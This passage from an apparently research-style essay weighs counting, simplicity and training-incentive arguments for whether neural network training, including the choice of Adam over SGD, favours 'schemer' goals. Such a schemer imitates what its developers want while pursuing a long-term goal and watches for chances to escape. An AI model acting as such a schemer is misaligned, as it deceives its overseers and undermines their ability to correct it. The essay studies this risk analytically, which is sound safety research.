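Hubinger replied that he had meant all along to count programs, or settings of the weights, rather than the functions they implement. Such a count predicts that networks will generalise. Suppose every program has 100 bits and ignores the bits it doesn't need. A program that draws a straight line through the data needs 20 bits, so the other 80 can take any value and 2⁸⁰ programs draw the line. A lookup table needs 60 bits to store the data, which leaves 2⁴⁰ possible tables. The programs that draw the line therefore outnumber the tables by about a trillion to one, even though the tables compute many more different functions.

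The same count can still favour schemers. Suppose programs are 100 bits long and every capable system needs 50 of those bits to understand the world. Specifying the intended goal takes another 30 bits, which leaves 20 free. A schemer needs only 5 bits to make its goal a long-term one, which leaves 45 free. There are then 2²⁰ programs with the intended goal and 2⁴⁵ schemers. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay therefore describes counting and simplicity as two forms of the same argument, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free.

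This reply answers the comparison with overfitting, but it makes the argument depend on quantities that nobody knows. Hubinger himself accepts that we don't understand the weight space of real networks well enough to do the count. It may also be unclear what to count. Belrose and Pope argue that a trained network need not store a goal in a separate place, and that talk of its goals may only summarise its behaviour. Unlike the volume of weights that produce a certain behaviour, the volume of weights that have a certain goal is not well defined until someone says which weights have that goal.

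In a different reply, Carlsmith agrees that hazy counting would once have given overfitting a substantial probability, but doesn't think its failure there is much evidence about scheming. Suppose a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, and we know nothing about Bob's tastes. It's reasonable to guess that he ate at a Chinese one. Learning that he plays golf, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, barely changes that guess. To apply the lesson of overfitting to scheming, we would need to know which property of networks that generalise makes training favour them, and whether schemers have it too.

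Commenters on the essay also disagree about an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a system was trained on a video game whose coin was always at the right edge. It learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes corrected this. One commenter argues that training could have found any of an astronomical number of strange rules that fitted the new episodes, yet it found the intended one. This is good evidence against unweighted counting but weaker evidence about schemers, because a capable schemer would go to the coin wherever the developers put it.

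The objection to unweighted counting holds for Adam as well as SGD, since networks trained with either optimizer generalise. Hubinger's reply depends more on the optimizer, because weighting goals by volume predicts what training will find only if the optimizer samples roughly in proportion to volume.

### The simplicity argument

Hubinger also compares the simplest member of each class. He divides a model into a world model, a planning procedure, and an objective, and assumes that all capable models share the first two, so only their objectives differ in complexity. The intended objective may take a long description, whereas a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term objective. As developers train for more complex objectives, schemers should eventually have the advantage.

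This argument assumes that goals with short descriptions fill more of weight space and that training finds goals in proportion to the space they fill. Only the second assumption depends on the optimizer. The experiments on seven-input networks support the first for simple functions, but nobody has shown that it holds for goals.

Carlsmith argues that a model probably saves only a tiny share of its parameters by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, so leaving one out would free about a millionth of the model's capacity or less. A schemer can't save even that much, because it needs to understand what its developers want in order to imitate it. The relevant difference is therefore in how many parameters the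 model needs to use one concept as a goal instead of another, once it has both.

If leaving out a concept freed a million parameters that would each otherwise need one bit of precision, the simpler goal would have about 10^300,000 times the volume. If the goal is only a pointer to one of 10,000 concepts the model already has, any pointer takes about 13 bits, however complex the concept. Two pointers whose lengths differed by a bit or two would differ in volume by a factor of only 2 to 4. The argument is therefore compatible with ratios so large that the optimizer is irrelevant and with ratios so small that the optimizer could determine which goal the network learns.

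Belrose and Pope add that "simple" is ambiguous. If a simple goal is one with a short description in a code that gives likelier things shorter descriptions, then simple goals are likely by definition, and we can't use our ordinary sense of simplicity to identify them.

### When Adam could change the answer

If two goals fit the training data equally well, the odds of learning one rather than the other are the ratio of their volumes multiplied by any bias of the optimizer. The table assumes that goal A has the larger volume and that the optimizer is biased toward goal B.

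| Volume of A relative to B | Optimizer's factor in favour of B | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵⁰ | 10 | 10⁴⁹ to 1 |
| 10⁵⁰ | 100 | 10⁴⁸ to 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 to 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 3 to 100 |

In the first two rows, replacing a perfect sampler with Adam would make no practical difference. In the last two, it would reduce A's share of runs from 75 per cent to 23 per cent in one case and 3 per cent in the other.

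Applying this to goals means extrapolating from experiments on small networks, and it is unknown which rows describe goals that agree on all the training data. The random-label experiment suggests that the optimizer matters more when volumes are closer together. Vasudeva and colleagues' coloured-patch experiment suggests that, at least for simple visual features, the optimizer can change how much a network relies on each of two rules that both fit every training image. Nobody measured the volumes of the two rules, and neither rule is a goal in the sense these arguments require.

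The closest measurement may be Scherlis and Belrose's comparison of a normal image classifier with a poisoned one. The two networks behaved almost identically on ordinary training images, but their volumes differed. They hope that such estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but for now the method could reveal only very large differences in a language model. Their estimate for Pythia 31M has an exponent of about 360 million, so a 10⁵⁰-fold difference in volume would change the exponent by one part in seven million. The estimate is also only a lower bound.

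We also can't assume that Adam's effect is only a factor of 10 or 100, because small effects on many weights multiply. If Adam made the required values of 1,000 weights each 1.1 times as likely, and the effects were independent, the combined factor would be about 10⁴¹. Volumes also multiply. Requiring 50 extra weights to each fall within a tenth of their range reduces a volume by a factor of 10⁵⁰. If the optimizer's bias grows with the volume ratio, a large ratio doesn't reassure us that the choice of optimizer is unimportant.

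The kind of bias also matters. Suppose Adam acted as if every volume were replaced by its square root, in line with Scherlis and Belrose's conjecture about adaptive optimizers. Volume ratios would shrink, from 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁵ or from 3 to 1.7, but the order of two individual goals would never reverse.

The effect on whole classes of goals could be different. Suppose there are a million schemer goals, each with a thousandth of the volume of the intended goal. Sampling in proportion to volume gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of some schemer, but sampling in proportion to the square root of volume raises the odds to about 32,000 to 1. If there were instead a single simple schemer goal with a million times the volume of the intended one, taking square roots would lower the odds in its favour from a million to 1 to 1,000 to 1. An optimizer that flattens differences in volume can therefore strengthen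 a counting argument while weakening a simplicity argument. Adam can't flatten the differences completely, because it would then sample uniformly from the functions that fit the training data, and networks trained with it would not generalise.

If the sampling premise fails, both reassuring and alarming arguments lose support. For example, it would weaken an argument that training will find the intended goal because functions that generalise well fill most of weight space. Belrose and Pope suggest that networks' bias toward functions that change little with their inputs counts against scheming, because a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. If this bias comes from the architecture, its effect on the final goal depends on how closely the optimizer follows the prior. Belrose and Pope's objection to the principle of indifference doesn't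 depend on sampling, but removing a bad reason to expect scheming doesn't show that scheming is improbable.

### Arguments from training incentives

Other arguments for scheming depend on the path training takes and need no premise about volume. Carlsmith discusses two. In the first, a system might acquire an ambitious long-term goal in the ordinary course of training and start scheming once it understands its situation. In the second, the system might understand its situation while its goal still earns less than the maximum reward, and the easiest way for training to raise the reward might be to turn it into a schemer. This second argument uses the fact that many goals lead to scheming, but only to suggest that one of them is likely to be close to the system's current goal.

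Hubinger gives a detailed version of the argument for the case in which the path of training matters. A system first learns a rough substitute for the intended goal, such as collecting coins in the current game. Later it learns more about what its developers want than its goal reflects. If training then extends the goal to all future coins, the system has a reason to use everything it knows about what they want, and its performance improves at once. After that, its performance no longer depends on what its goal is, so the reward provides no signal for correcting it.

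Incentives can also work against scheming. A schemer has to use computation to work out why it should behave well and whether it has a chance to escape. Carlsmith thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs any benefit from having a simpler goal. Before a system understands its training, a long-term goal will also sometimes lead it to give up reward, which training will penalise. Simplicity can itself be an incentive if a simpler goal frees parameters that the system can use to get more reward. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to think that training selects for simplicity.

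These incentives exist under both SGD and Adam, but the optimizer can affect which change happens first. Suppose extending a goal into the future depends on weights with small, steady gradients, and correcting the goal depends on weights with large ones. Because Adam evens out the step sizes, the schemer's goal would be more likely under Adam than under SGD to form before the correction was complete. If the gradient sizes were swapped, Adam would favor the correction instead.
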